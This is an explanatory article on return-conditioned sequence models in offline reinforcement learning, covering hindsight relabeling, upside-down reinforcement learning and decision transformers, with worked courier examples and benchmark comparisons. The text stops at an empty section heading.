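# Return-conditioned sequence models and planning by conditioning on success

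## Turning a predictor of behavior into a policy

A return-conditioned sequence model learns to predict recorded behavior and is then used to choose actions. It is trained on records of past attempts at a task, each with a score for how well it went. The model learns which actions tend to appear in attempts that ended well and which in attempts that ended badly. To get useful behavior, the user gives the model a good score as input and carries out the actions it predicts. The approach belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions over time, but the model is trained by ordinary prediction, much like a language model is trained on text.

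### The vocabulary, on a courier's round

A courier's delivery shift can illustrate the basic terms. The *state* is everything relevant to the next decision, such as the van's location, the parcels still aboard and the time. An *action* is a choice the driver can make, such as which road to take. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, here one point for every parcel that arrives on time. A *trajectory* is the full record of one shift's states, actions and rewards in order, and the *return* is the sum of those rewards. A shift with 42 on-time deliveries has a return of 42. If 30 of them came before lunch, the *return-to-go* at lunch is the remaining 12. Textbook definitions, such as the one in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also multiply later rewards by a discount factor, which keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. This example omits the factor because a shift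 does end.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Drivers follow a policy even if they couldn't write it down. If eight in ten turn onto the main road at the depot gate, their policy gives that turn a probability of 0.8 there. The *behavior policy* is the policy that produced the records, or the mixture of policies if drivers with different habits produced them. A *value function* gives the expected future return from a state, or from a state and an action, assuming a particular policy makes all later choices. The *advantage* of an action is how much higher its expected return is than the policy's average in that state.

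Now suppose the courier firm wants better driving but has only its logs to work with. This is *offline reinforcement learning*, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines as using previously collected data without collecting more online. The restriction is common outside research. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a hospital that cannot assign treatments at random to find the best dose, and a firm that inherits ten years of transaction logs and wants a better pricing rule without running new experiments.

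The simplest way to use the logs is *behavior cloning*, which means training a model to predict the recorded action from the state, then acting on its predictions. This works well if the drivers were experts, but if their skill varied, the model reproduces the same mix of good and bad driving.

A more ambitious method is Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action in every state and then takes the action with the highest estimate. This can fail badly on a fixed log, because the method has to extrapolate the values of actions that the log doesn't contain, such as a road that no driver ever took from a given junction. Choosing the highest estimate then favors actions whose values are overestimated. These errors feed into the values of earlier states, and Rawat describes them as compounding geometrically over the length of the task. Researchers have developed several fixes, most of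 which make the method pessimistic about actions that the data barely cover.

### Adding the outcome to the input

Return-conditioned models keep the training procedure of behavior cloning and change one thing. The model receives the state and also the outcome that the attempt went on to have, and it predicts the action from both. It therefore learns

P(action | state, outcome),

the probability of each action given where the driver was and how things turned out. The outcome is available in training because the log is complete: by the time anyone trains on Monday's shift, everybody knows how Monday ended. At the moment of use the outcome has not happened yet, so the user fills in the one they would like.

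Any model of this kind is an *outcome-conditioned predictor*. When the outcome is a return, the method is called *return-conditioned supervised learning*, and the return the user specifies is the *target return*. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) write the training loss as the negative log probability the model gave each recorded action, summed over all recorded steps. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 60% of the punctual trips from the depot took the ring road, the best prediction for "depot, punctual" is a 60% chance of the ring road. When the model is used, a second function supplies the target, which usually starts at a constant and falls by the amount of each reward received.

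This method doesn't require a transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models, although its best-known version, the decision transformer, uses one. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) found that a plain two-layer network trained this way was competitive with far more complicated methods in every group of tasks tested.

### What the conditioned policy is

The policy that comes out has an exact relation to the behavior policy, and two lines of probability are enough to find it. Write s for the state, a for the action, o for the outcome and β(a | s) for the behavior policy. The probability that action a and outcome o both occur in state s can be split up in either order:

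P(a, o | s) = β(a | s) × P(o | s, a)

P(a, o | s) = P(o | s) × P(a | s, o)

Setting the right-hand sides equal and dividing by P(o | s) gives Bayes' rule:

**P(a | s, o) = β(a | s) × P(o | s, a) / P(o | s)**

The conditioned policy is the behavior policy with each action's probability multiplied by a ratio. The ratio is how often the outcome follows that action in the current state, divided by how often it follows on average over the actions the behavior policy takes there. An action that leads to the outcome three times as often as the average therefore becomes three times as likely.

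When the outcome is either success or failure and success earns a reward of one, P(o | s, a) for success is the value of the action under the behavior policy. The model has therefore learned a value function implicitly. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version of this result for outcomes that occur at some point in the discounted future, and concludes that outcome-conditioned methods reweight the recorded actions by their values.

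If the action doesn't affect the outcome, the ratio in the formula is one and the result is behavior cloning. If the behavior policy never takes an action, that action keeps probability zero no matter how good it would have been. If the outcome never occurs from a given state, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) therefore imposes the identity only where its right-hand side is well defined. None of these properties holds exactly for a trained network, which approximates the formula where it has data and outputs probabilities for any input, even where the formula is undefined.

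### A worked example

Reduce the courier's job to one decision. A single parcel has to cross town by a deadline, and the driver can take the main road (action A) or the ring road (action B). Out of habit the drivers take A 80% of the time, though A gets the parcel there on time in only 10% of trips and B in 60%. Over 1,000 trips the log looks like this:

| Action | Trips | On time | Share of all trips | Share of on-time trips |
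|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, main road | 800 | 80 | 80% | 40% |
| B, ring road | 200 | 120 | 20% | 60% |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 100% |

The last column is the conditioned policy. The formula gives the same figures. The average success rate is 20%, so the ratio is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5 for A and 0.60 / 0.20 = 3 for B, which turns A's 80% into 40% and B's 20% into 60%. A van that follows the new policy arrives on time with probability 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.40, double the original 20%.

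The table also shows a second way to get the same policy. If we discard the 800 late trips and clone the behavior in the remaining 200, the clone will take A 40% of the time. Discarding failures and conditioning on success have the same target, but in practice a conditioned model also trains on the late trips and can predict actions for other outcomes.

### Reweighting is not maximizing

According to the table, sending every van by the ring road would make 60% of trips punctual. The conditioned policy instead sends four vans in ten down a road that fails nine times out of ten, because many of the recorded successes came that way. Training taught the model to predict accurately what drivers did on punctual trips, which is different from choosing routes that make trips punctual. Eysenbach and colleagues make the same distinction between the prediction objective that these methods optimize and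 the control objective that their users have in mind.

The size of the gap depends on the data, and *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an exact measure. In each state, the expected advantage of the conditioned policy, as a fraction of the old success rate, equals the variance of the success rates across the recorded actions divided by the square of their mean. In the courier example, the mean is 0.20. Action A makes up 80% of the recorded actions and has a success rate 0.10 below the mean, while B makes up 20% and has a success rate 0.40 above it, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.04. Dividing by 0.20 squared gives 1, a gain of 100%, which is the doubling found above.

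The gain almost disappears when the actions' success rates are closer. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the behavior policy chooses evenly between them. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of choosing them to 49.5% and 50.5%, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. That is one hundredth of the possible improvement, even though enough data would clearly show which option is better.

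Exact conditioning on success never lowers the probability of success, in one-step tasks or longer ones. Russo proves that, to a first approximation, the conditioned policy is the best among all policies within a certain distance of the recorded behavior. The distance measure heavily penalizes moving probability onto rare actions, and the variation in success rates sets the limit. Conditioning therefore does solve an optimization problem, but only within a tight limit that nobody chose. The guarantee covers the event that the records label as success. If that label is only a proxy for what the user wants, conditioning on it may make what the user wants less likely.

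Dynamic programming, the method inside Q-learning, instead computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow, assuming the best action in each of those. Suppose half the drivers leave the depot by the left gate and arrive on time half the time. The others leave by the right gate and reach a junction where one exit always gets them there on time and the other never does, but only one driver in ten takes the good exit. In the logs, the left gate succeeds 50% of the time and the right gate 10%, so conditioning on success sends five drivers in six to the left. At the junction it always picks the good exit, since every punctual driver there took it, and the overall success rate rises from 30% to about 58%. Dynamic programming values the junction at 100%, the success rate of its best exit, and uses that value for the right gate, so it sends every driver to the right.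 Conditioning scores the right gate lower because it uses what drivers typically did afterwards. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) shows more generally that where the data leave room for many successive improvements to a policy, methods that make many of them outperform methods that make one.

Q-learning has trouble with fixed logs because it searches over actions for the highest estimate, which tends to select overestimated ones. Conditioning on return avoids this search and needs no value function, which is usually the delicate part to train. But according to Brandfonbrener and colleagues, it requires stricter conditions than Q-learning to reach the best policy: an environment with almost no randomness, a well-chosen target, and data in which that target occurs.

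### What the variants condition on

Most methods in this family share the identity above and differ in what they use as the outcome. Decision transformers and upside-down reinforcement learning use a return, so the user asks for a number, such as 50 parcels by the end of the shift. Goal-conditioned methods use a state to be reached, such as the van standing at a given address. Some of them generate the whole route, or a video of it, before working out the actions. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) describes the basic form of goal conditioning as a filter for actions that later reached the goal.

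A success label is cruder, since it marks only whether the whole attempt succeeded, and it is the usual choice with language models. A developer samples many answers to a question, keeps the correct ones and trains the model on those. Russo counts this as the same operation as conditioning on success.

Training on learning histories extends this approach furthest. Each history records many attempts by a learner that was getting better, and the model predicts the next action from everything before it, including earlier failures. The model isn't given a desired outcome. Because the learner's actions improve over the course of the record, a model that continues the record accurately has to produce improving actions too.

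## Learning from relabeled attempts: hindsight goals and upside-down reinforcement learning

*Hindsight relabeling* replaces the goal of an attempt with whatever the attempt achieved, so that every attempt becomes an example of success at something. If a courier sets out for the station but ends up at the harbor, the log of the trip is still a correct example of how to reach the harbor.

Relabeling is most useful when a policy has to learn from its own attempts, since nearly all the early ones fail. The methods below therefore mostly work online. The policy makes some attempts, a training step relabels them and updates the policy, and the updated policy makes more attempts.

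### Hindsight experience replay

Leslie Kaelbling proposed learning in hindsight in 1993, and Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, combined it with deep neural networks. They use a simple puzzle to show why it helps. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 at every step until the row matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so a policy that starts at random will practically never reach the target. Every attempt then earns the same string of −1s, which leaves the learner nothing to learn from. A deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network as the value function) solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits. With relabeled attempts added to its training data, it solved the puzzle for up to 50.

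The method stores every step of every attempt in a *replay buffer*, a memory of past experience used for training. It stores each step once with the original goal and again with several goals that the attempt did reach, recomputing the reward for each goal. This relabeling is valid because the goal affects only which actions the policy chooses, not how the world responds to them. The method then uses dynamic programming on all these copies to train a value function that takes the goal as an extra input. Because the original goals stay in the buffer, the value function learns from failures as well as from relabeled successes.

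The main experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a spot beyond the arm's reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was close enough to the target. The underlying learning method solved all three tasks with relabeling and none without it. Relabeling worked best with four or eight substitute goals per step, drawn from states that occurred later in the same attempt. Using more than eight worsened results because the relabeled copies too heavily outnumbered the data with original goals. On a physical arm, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, then in all five after retraining with noise in the observed positions.

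### Cloning without a value function

*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) kept the relabeling and removed the value function. If a policy took action a in state s and was in state g h steps later, a is probably a reasonable action for getting from s to g in h steps. The paper's method, *goal-conditioned supervised learning*, trains the policy to predict a from s, g and h. Each pair of an earlier and a later step gives one training example, so a 50-step attempt yields 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 examples. The policy then attempts new goals, and the method relabels those attempts and trains on everything collected so far.

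Success here means being at the goal when time runs out, with no credit for getting there early. A route with a long detour is therefore as good an example as a direct one, provided both end at the goal. The learned policies turned out to be fairly direct, although training on such examples could in theory teach roundabout routes.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks: moving through rooms, pushing an object, landing a spacecraft, opening a door and turning an object with a robotic claw. They compared it with a value-based method that used hindsight experience replay and with PPO, a popular method that adjusts a policy directly toward higher reward. Cloning matched or beat both on four tasks, by a large margin on pushing and the claw, and did slightly worse than PPO on the door. It was also less sensitive to training settings than the value-based method. Learning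 slowed considerably when a fixed policy collected all the data, so it was important to keep collecting new attempts with the updated policy.

For environments without randomness there is a guarantee. If the data cover every action, the policy that minimizes the prediction loss is also the best at reaching goals. The reason is simple: any action on record as leading to g in h steps can lead there again. For environments in general, Ghosh and colleagues prove only a lower bound,

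J(π) ≥ J_clone(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C.

Here J(π) is the probability that policy π reaches its goal, J_clone(π) is the cloning objective, T is the length of an attempt, α is the largest difference between the new policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data, and C is a constant. Training raises the first term on the right. But raising a lower bound on J(π) doesn't necessarily raise J(π), and two later papers found cases where J(π) falls.

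### Commands for a return and a deadline

*Upside-down reinforcement learning* uses a return as the outcome. Jürgen Schmidhuber set out the principles in 2019, and Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues turned them into a working algorithm in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The name comes from reversing a value function, so that the return is an input and the action is the prediction.

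The full input is a state and a *command*, which consists of a desired return and a horizon, the number of steps in which to earn it. The right output for each action is again a frequency in the data, the fraction of recorded stretches with this starting state, length and total reward that began with that action. The horizon can change the output. Suppose action 1 earns two points and leads to a state where the only available action loses one point, while action 2 earns one point and ends the attempt. The right choice is action 2 for the command "one point in one step" and action 1 for "one point in two steps". Larger problems have too many combinations of state and command to count, so a neural network learns to estimate the fractions.

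The online algorithm works as follows.

1. Fill a replay buffer with a few attempts that use random actions.
2. Train the model on the buffer. Pick an attempt and two moments in it. The input is the state at the earlier moment, the total reward between the two moments and the number of steps between them. The correct answer is the action at the earlier moment.
3. Choose new commands. Select the attempts with the highest returns, set the desired horizon to their average length, and draw the desired return at random between their mean return and one standard deviation above it.
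4. Run the model on those commands. After every step, subtract the reward just received from the desired return and subtract one from the desired horizon.
5. Add the new attempts to the buffer, keep only the best ones, and return to step 2.

If the courier's best shifts averaged 42 parcels with a standard deviation of 3, the next commands would be for between 42 and 45 parcels. If a van starts with a command for 44 parcels in 480 minutes and delivers one in the first minute, its command becomes 43 parcels in 479 minutes. Some of the new shifts will do better than the old ones, partly because the model generalizes from lower returns to higher ones and partly because it samples its actions at random. Those shifts enter the buffer and raise the next round of commands.

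The training loss in step 2 does not favor high returns. Only steps 3 and 5 push the model toward them, by determining what to ask for and which attempts to keep. In experiments, Srivastava and colleagues also restricted step 2 to stretches that run to the end of an attempt, since only the total return mattered. To test the model, they asked for the mean return of the best attempts, assuming the environment would let it repeat what it had done before.

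They compared the algorithm with established methods on four tasks, with 20 runs of each.

| Task | Result | Compared with established methods |
|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | Solved, with an average return over 200 | Similar to a deep Q-network, behind the policy-gradient method A2C |
| Dodging fireballs, from screen images | Steady learning | Clearly ahead of both |
| Swimming with a three-link robot | Consistent progress | Ahead of PPO and a related method, TRPO; level with the value-based method DDPG |
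| Balancing a double pendulum | Most runs reached the maximum of about 9,300; some failed | Much slower |

Upside-down reinforcement learning did comparatively better when Srivastava and colleagues withheld all reward until the last step of each attempt. It kept much of its performance and improved on the pendulum, while most of the established methods became unstable or very slow, or failed completely. It uses only the total reward over a stretch of steps, so it doesn't need to pass information about a late reward back through earlier states one step at a time.

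One trained spacecraft model also followed commands for returns well below its best. The correlation between requested and obtained returns was about 0.98, although most of the model's later training data had returns near the maximum. When the command was simply another input alongside the state, the network could learn to ignore it, and results varied widely between runs. Designs in which the command multiplied the network's internal signals were more reliable.

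A command can also specify a return above a given number. In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) trained models on commands for "more than", "exactly" or "less than" a number, using pairs of recorded attempts to determine which relation held. On a task with six actions worth one to six points, "more than" commands led mostly to the six-point action. On CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, these commands usually produced returns only slightly above the stated number, so they did not reliably produce the highest return the model could achieve. Ashley and colleagues also wrote that these methods had succeeded mainly on fixed datasets and still struggled online. They suspected that a buffer full of high returns makes a model forget how to produce lower ones.

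### Reward-conditioned policies and policy generators

Aviral Kumar, Xue Bin Peng and Sergey Levine developed *reward-conditioned policies* in 2019 from a different idea, that of improving a policy while keeping it close to the current one. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the method is very similar to upside-down reinforcement learning, but it discounts later rewards instead of including a horizon in the command. A version that conditions on estimated advantages performs better but requires a value estimate.

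Srivastava and colleagues, whose method competes with this one, point out a mismatch in the version that conditions on returns. Training pairs each state with the return still to come, but the target stays fixed while the policy acts. In a task that gives one point per step for 100 steps, the last states are paired with returns near one in training but with a target near 100 when the policy acts. Subtracting rewards from the target, as in step 4 above, avoids the mismatch.

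*Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators* (Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that outputs a whole policy instead of a single action. One network, the generator, takes a desired return and produces the weights of a second network, which then acts. The buffer stores past sets of weights with the return each one achieved, and the generator learns to reproduce the weights from the return. Random noise in the generated weights provides exploration. An earlier system, GoGePo, needed another network to evaluate the generated policies, but this one does not.

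On Hopper, a one-legged robot and the hardest of three tasks, the generator matched GoGePo with a mean return of 2,070. It scored 300 against GoGePo's 320 on the swimming robot and reached the maximum of 1,000 on a pendulum task, though more slowly than GoGePo. It could also generate policies for returns absent from its training data. Two very different networks can earn the same return, however, and training toward both pulls the generator's output toward the average of their weights, which may work badly. Di Ventura and colleagues rarely saw this problem. They suggest that the generator's initial weights keep its outputs similar enough that averaging does no harm.

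### When relabeling makes a policy worse

Relabeling assumes that an action which led to an outcome was a good way to get it. In a random environment, the action may have been a poor choice that happened to work. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, built a very small example in which this error persists and harms the learned policy.

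The example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions with the same names. Every attempt starts in state 0 and lasts one step. Each action leads to the state of the same name with probability 0.6 and to the other state with probability 0.4. The goal is state 0 in half the attempts and state 1 in the other half. The best policy always takes the action that matches the goal, and it succeeds 60% of the time. Over 1,000 attempts by this policy, the expected counts are:

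| Action | Ended in state 0 | Ended in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 0 (500 attempts) | 300 | 200 |
| Action 1 (500 attempts) | 200 | 300 |

Relabeling then replaces each attempt's goal with the state it reached. Of the 500 attempts that ended in state 0, 300 used action 0 and 200 used action 1, so a model trained on them takes the right action for goal 0 only 60% of the time. The same holds for goal 1, so the success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. One round of training makes an optimal policy worse because relabeling treats the 400 failures as correct demonstrations for the opposite goal.

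Further rounds don't help, because the two actions remain equally common in the combined data and every round produces the same 60–40 policy. Despite the word "diverge" in the paper's title, the policy is stable but suboptimal, and more data would not change it. Štrupl and colleagues prove that the method cannot converge to the best policy whenever two goals have different best actions in the same state, one step from the end, and every action has some chance of reaching either goal. In deterministic environments, it does converge to the best policy.

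This is consistent with Russo's proof that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. The proof compares the conditioned policy with one that ignores the goal and takes each action as often as it appears in the data. Here each action appears half the time, so that policy reaches either goal 50% of the time, and conditioning raises the rate to 52%. The policy that collected the data did better than 50% because it chose actions according to its goal, but relabeling discards the record of which goal it was pursuing.

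Eysenbach and colleagues describe each round of relabeling and cloning as averaging the policies for all the goals and then reweighting the actions by Bayes' rule. The averaging can lower performance more than the reweighting raises it. In one of their examples, with two tasks and a single state, one round lowers performance by about 13%. In another, with three actions and three tasks, only action 1 solves task 1. Action 1 also solves task 3 with probability 0.3, while action 3 does so with probability 0.4. The policy for task 1 soon takes action 1 every time, which adds many examples of that action to the shared data and distorts the policies for the other tasks. After repeated rounds, the policies for tasks 2 and 3 are worse than at the start.

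Averaging hurts when goals share states but need different actions. It does no harm if different goals lead through different states, and it can reduce noise if they call for similar actions. A user who cares about one outcome can avoid the problem by asking for only that outcome during data collection. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeated conditioning on a fixed success event converges to the best policy among the actions the initial policy already takes. Upside-down reinforcement learning is in between, since it uses many commands but concentrates them on a narrow range of high returns. The analysis by Štrupl and colleagues leaves out the method's preference for the best attempts. Srivastava and colleagues note that relabeled attempts in a random environment show only what *can* fulfill a command, and suggest that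 their policies did well anyway because the policies could react to unexpected events.

For users with many goals, Eysenbach and colleagues propose a correction that cancels the averaging. It trains a second model, π_N, to predict actions from the state alone, and then acts according to

new policy(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s, g) × π(a | s, g) / π_N(a | s),

where β(a | s, g) is the policy that pursued goal g during data collection and π(a | s, g) is the relabeled clone. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two clones is proportional to how often g follows action a. Guidance, a way of strengthening the effect of a condition, uses the same ratio. Here it reweights the goal's own policy instead of the average over all goals.

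In the two-state example, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 for the right action and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for the wrong one. The best policy never takes the wrong action, so the correction leaves it unchanged. A policy that starts by choosing at random takes the right action 60% of the time after one round, 69% after two and 77% after three, and the share keeps rising toward 100%. For longer tasks, the convergence proof also requires discarding relabeled attempts whose actions would have been much more or less likely under the policy for the new goal. Eysenbach and colleagues found this unnecessary in practice.

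The correction matters more when the data is unbalanced. On the benchmark tasks from Ghosh and colleagues, it improved results by a median of 3%. When Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the same tasks so that some actions were much more common than others, the median improvement was 149%, and when they skewed the goals, it was 62%. They suspect that the original benchmarks were accidentally easy for relabeling because their actions and goals were spread almost evenly, which may not be true of real data.

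## How a decision transformer is trained and run

A decision transformer predicts each action from the last several steps of a trajectory, including the return-to-go at each step. Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced it in *Decision Transformer* (2021) and built it on GPT, the transformer design behind OpenAI's language models. Upside-down reinforcement learning had already given a network a desired return and a horizon as inputs. Chen and colleagues left out the horizon, gave the network a longer history, and trained it only on fixed datasets.

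### From a trajectory to a training example

A transformer processes a sequence of *tokens*, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. A decision transformer has three tokens for each step of a trajectory:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here Rₜ is the return-to-go at step t, sₜ is the state and aₜ is the action. Suppose a courier shift has four steps with rewards of 2, 0, 1 and 1. Adding each step's reward to all later rewards gives returns-to-go of 4, 2, 2 and 1. The sequence contains these sums instead of the rewards because the model has to choose each action based on the reward still to come.

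The model's input covers only the last K steps, or at most 3K tokens, where K is the *context length*. Chen and colleagues used 20 steps for most simulated robots and 30 or 50 for Atari games. Separate learned layers turn returns, states and actions into vectors of the same length. The model then adds a learned vector for the step number, which is the same for all three tokens of a step.

Each layer of the transformer combines information from different tokens through *attention*. It computes a query q, a key k and a content vector v from every token, then calculates a new vector for token i:

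zᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over j ≤ i

The weights wᵢⱼ are proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) and add up to one, so tokens whose keys better match the query get more weight. The restriction to j ≤ i, called the *causal mask*, prevents each token from using information from later tokens. The model predicts aₜ from its output at sₜ, which depends on Rₜ, sₜ and earlier tokens, but not on aₜ or anything after it. Training can therefore use all K actions in a stretch as targets at once.

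For discrete actions, such as the buttons of a game controller, the loss is the negative log probability of the recorded action. For continuous actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints, it is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. The best prediction under squared error is the average of the actions recorded for a given input, which may be an action that nobody took. For example, if half the punctual drivers pass some roadworks on the left and half on the right, and nothing in the input distinguishes them, the average action is to drive into the roadworks.

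Chen and colleagues also tried training the model to predict states and returns, but this did not improve its performance.

### The loop at test time

When the model acts, the user supplies the first return-to-go and a simple loop updates it:

1. Set R₁ to the target return and observe the first state.
2. Have the model predict an action, and carry it out.
3. Observe the reward and the next state.
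4. Subtract the reward from the return-to-go, and add the new return-to-go and state to the sequence.
5. Drop any steps older than the last K, and go back to step 2 until the attempt ends.

The following shift has a target return of 5 and a context length of 2. A place name stands for the full state.

| Step | Input tokens | Predicted action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, depot | ring road | 2 |
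| 2 | 5, depot, ring road, 3, market | high street | 0 |
| 3 | 3, market, high street, 3, station | bridge | 2 |
| 4 | 3, station, bridge, 1, harbor | quay | 1 |

The first two parcels arrive on time, so the return-to-go falls from 5 to 3. The high street earns nothing, which leaves 3 points for the last two steps. At step 3, the input no longer includes the depot. The shift ends with the requested return of 5, but nothing in the loop guarantees this. If the last parcel had been late, the return would have been 4. Subtracting each reward from the return-to-go only keeps the inputs consistent with the training data.

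Step 2 can sample an action from the predicted probabilities or take the most probable one, and this choice affects the success rate. In the example of the parcel crossing town, the ring road accounted for 60% of the on-time trips, so taking the most probable action sends every van by the ring road, which is the better route. But if drivers chose the main road 95% of the time instead of 80%, it would account for 76% of the on-time trips. Taking the most probable action would then send every van down the main road, and the success rate would be 10%, below the 12.5% in the data. Sampling would give a success rate of 22%.

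### The original results

Chen and colleagues mainly compared the decision transformer with behavior cloning and conservative Q-learning (CQL), a form of Q-learning that lowers its value estimates for actions the data don't support. For each Atari game, the data consisted of 500,000 steps, 1% of the experience a deep Q-network collected while learning the game. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a professional player gets 100.

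| Game | Decision transformer | CQL | Cloning all data | Cloning the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The decision transformer was competitive with CQL on three games and far behind on Qbert. Each score is an average over only three training runs, and on Breakout the standard deviation of 97.5 was larger than the decision transformer's lead over CQL.

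Reducing the context length to one lowered the score from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong. The drop is surprising because each state already included several recent frames, which are normally enough to choose an action. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer history helps the model identify which of the many policies in the data it is continuing.

*Key-to-Door* tests whether a method can connect an early action to a much later reward. The player starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. Reaching the door earns a reward only if the player picked up the key. The methods were trained on 10,000 attempts made with random actions, which succeed 3.1% of the time. The decision transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, CQL 13.3% and ordinary cloning 1.6%. The return-to-go at the first step depends on whether the attempt succeeded,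 so the model can associate picking up the key with success directly, while Q-learning has to work backward from the reward step by step.

Chen and colleagues found the same difference when they withheld all reward until the end of each attempt with Hopper, the one-legged robot. CQL had scored between 49 and 111 on the three Hopper datasets. With the delayed reward, it scored below 10 on all three, while the decision transformer's scores fell by at most seven points.

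The locomotion results cover three simulated robots, with three datasets for each from D4RL, a standard collection for offline reinforcement learning. The *medium* data come from a policy about a third as good as an expert. The *medium-replay* data are the experience a learner collected while training up to that level, and the *medium-expert* data are an equal mixture of medium and expert attempts. The table gives scores averaged over the nine datasets, where 100 is expert performance, alongside later results from Emmons and colleagues.

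| Method | Chen and colleagues | Emmons and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| CQL | 63.9 | 80.6 |
| Cloning all data | 47.7 | 51.9 |
| Cloning the best 10% | – | 74.0 |
| Two-layer network given a return | – | 71.7 |

The summary line in *Decision Transformer* lists 46.4 for cloning, but that average includes three more datasets, for a robot arm called Reacher. The difference in CQL's score matters more. Chen and colleagues copied it from the original CQL paper, which used an older version of the datasets with known problems. Emmons and colleagues reran CQL on the corrected version and kept the published decision transformer scores. With the new CQL score, the decision transformer went from leading CQL by 11 points to trailing it by 6.

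### Cloning only the best attempts

*Percentile behavior cloning* ranks the recorded attempts by return and trains only on the best few percent of the data, with no return as input. Chen and colleagues introduced it to find out whether the decision transformer was in effect doing the same thing. On the eight medium and medium-replay datasets, including Reacher, cloning the best 10% scored 56.7 on average, compared with 39.5 for cloning everything. The decision transformer's eight scores average 54.9, although the paper reports 56.1. On Key-to-Door, cloning only the successful attempts reached 95.1%, almost the same as the decision transformer's 94.6%.

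These results suggest that, with plenty of data, conditioning on a high return mainly selects the good attempts, as Bayes' rule predicts for a success label.

On Atari, filtering was much worse. The best 10% of the data amounted to about 50,000 steps, and on all four games, cloning only those steps scored lower than cloning the whole dataset. The decision transformer could learn from all the data and still favor the better attempts. Chen and colleagues attribute its advantage on these games to better generalization from the additional data, including attempts unlike the ones requested.

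They also call percentile cloning impractical, because finding the best percentage requires trying policies in the environment. But choosing the decision transformer's target return poses a similar problem. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target return separately for every task in their own return-conditioned method.

### Is the transformer necessary?

In *RvS*, Emmons and colleagues trained a two-layer network that receives only the current state and an outcome, which is either the average reward over the remaining steps or a state to reach. On locomotion tasks, the version given the average reward scored within three points of the decision transformer, so most of the performance on those tasks doesn't depend on attention or a long history.

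The choice of outcome had a much larger effect on two other groups of tasks. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to reach a location in a maze, the network averaged 25.6 when given a return and 53.5 when given the location, compared with 19.8 for a decision transformer with default settings. In Franka Kitchen, where a robot arm has to complete several chores, such as opening a microwave and flipping a switch, the network scored 1.0 when given a return and 54.0 when given a state with all the chores done. Emmons and colleagues suspect that the spatial information in a goal helps the network generalize. But goal conditioning requires the user to know what the reward is for. In Franka Kitchen, it also barely improved on plain cloning, which scored 51.5.

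The best networks were generally larger than those common in imitation learning. A conditioned network has to represent good, bad and mediocre behavior. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, helped on a small set of human kitchen demonstrations but hurt on a large Hopper dataset. On the tasks from Ghosh and colleagues, a network that gave each discrete action a probability did as well as or better than one that predicted a single bell curve over actions. A bell curve has only one peak, so it cannot represent two good actions with a bad one between them.

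In ordinary supervised learning, an easy way to make such choices is to measure prediction error on held-out data. That method was unreliable here. In the kitchen tasks, settings with nearly identical held-out error produced returns that differed by a factor of up to 1.4.

Emmons and colleagues also varied the target return for Walker, a two-legged robot, using a network trained on data from a medium policy and an expert. The network produced returns typical of one or the other, with none in between. A target of 100 led to a return of about 70, while a target of 110 led to about 105. The network seemed to be imitating one of the two groups of attempts, much as if the data had been filtered to leave only that group.

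Another experiment used data from random actions only. The two-layer network reached 62% of its goals on average across the five tasks from Ghosh and colleagues, compared with 58% for their method, which kept collecting new attempts. The higher average came entirely from the door-opening task, where the network succeeded 96% of the time and their method succeeded 28% of the time. The network did worse than their method on the other four tasks.

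### Conditioning on any statistic of the future

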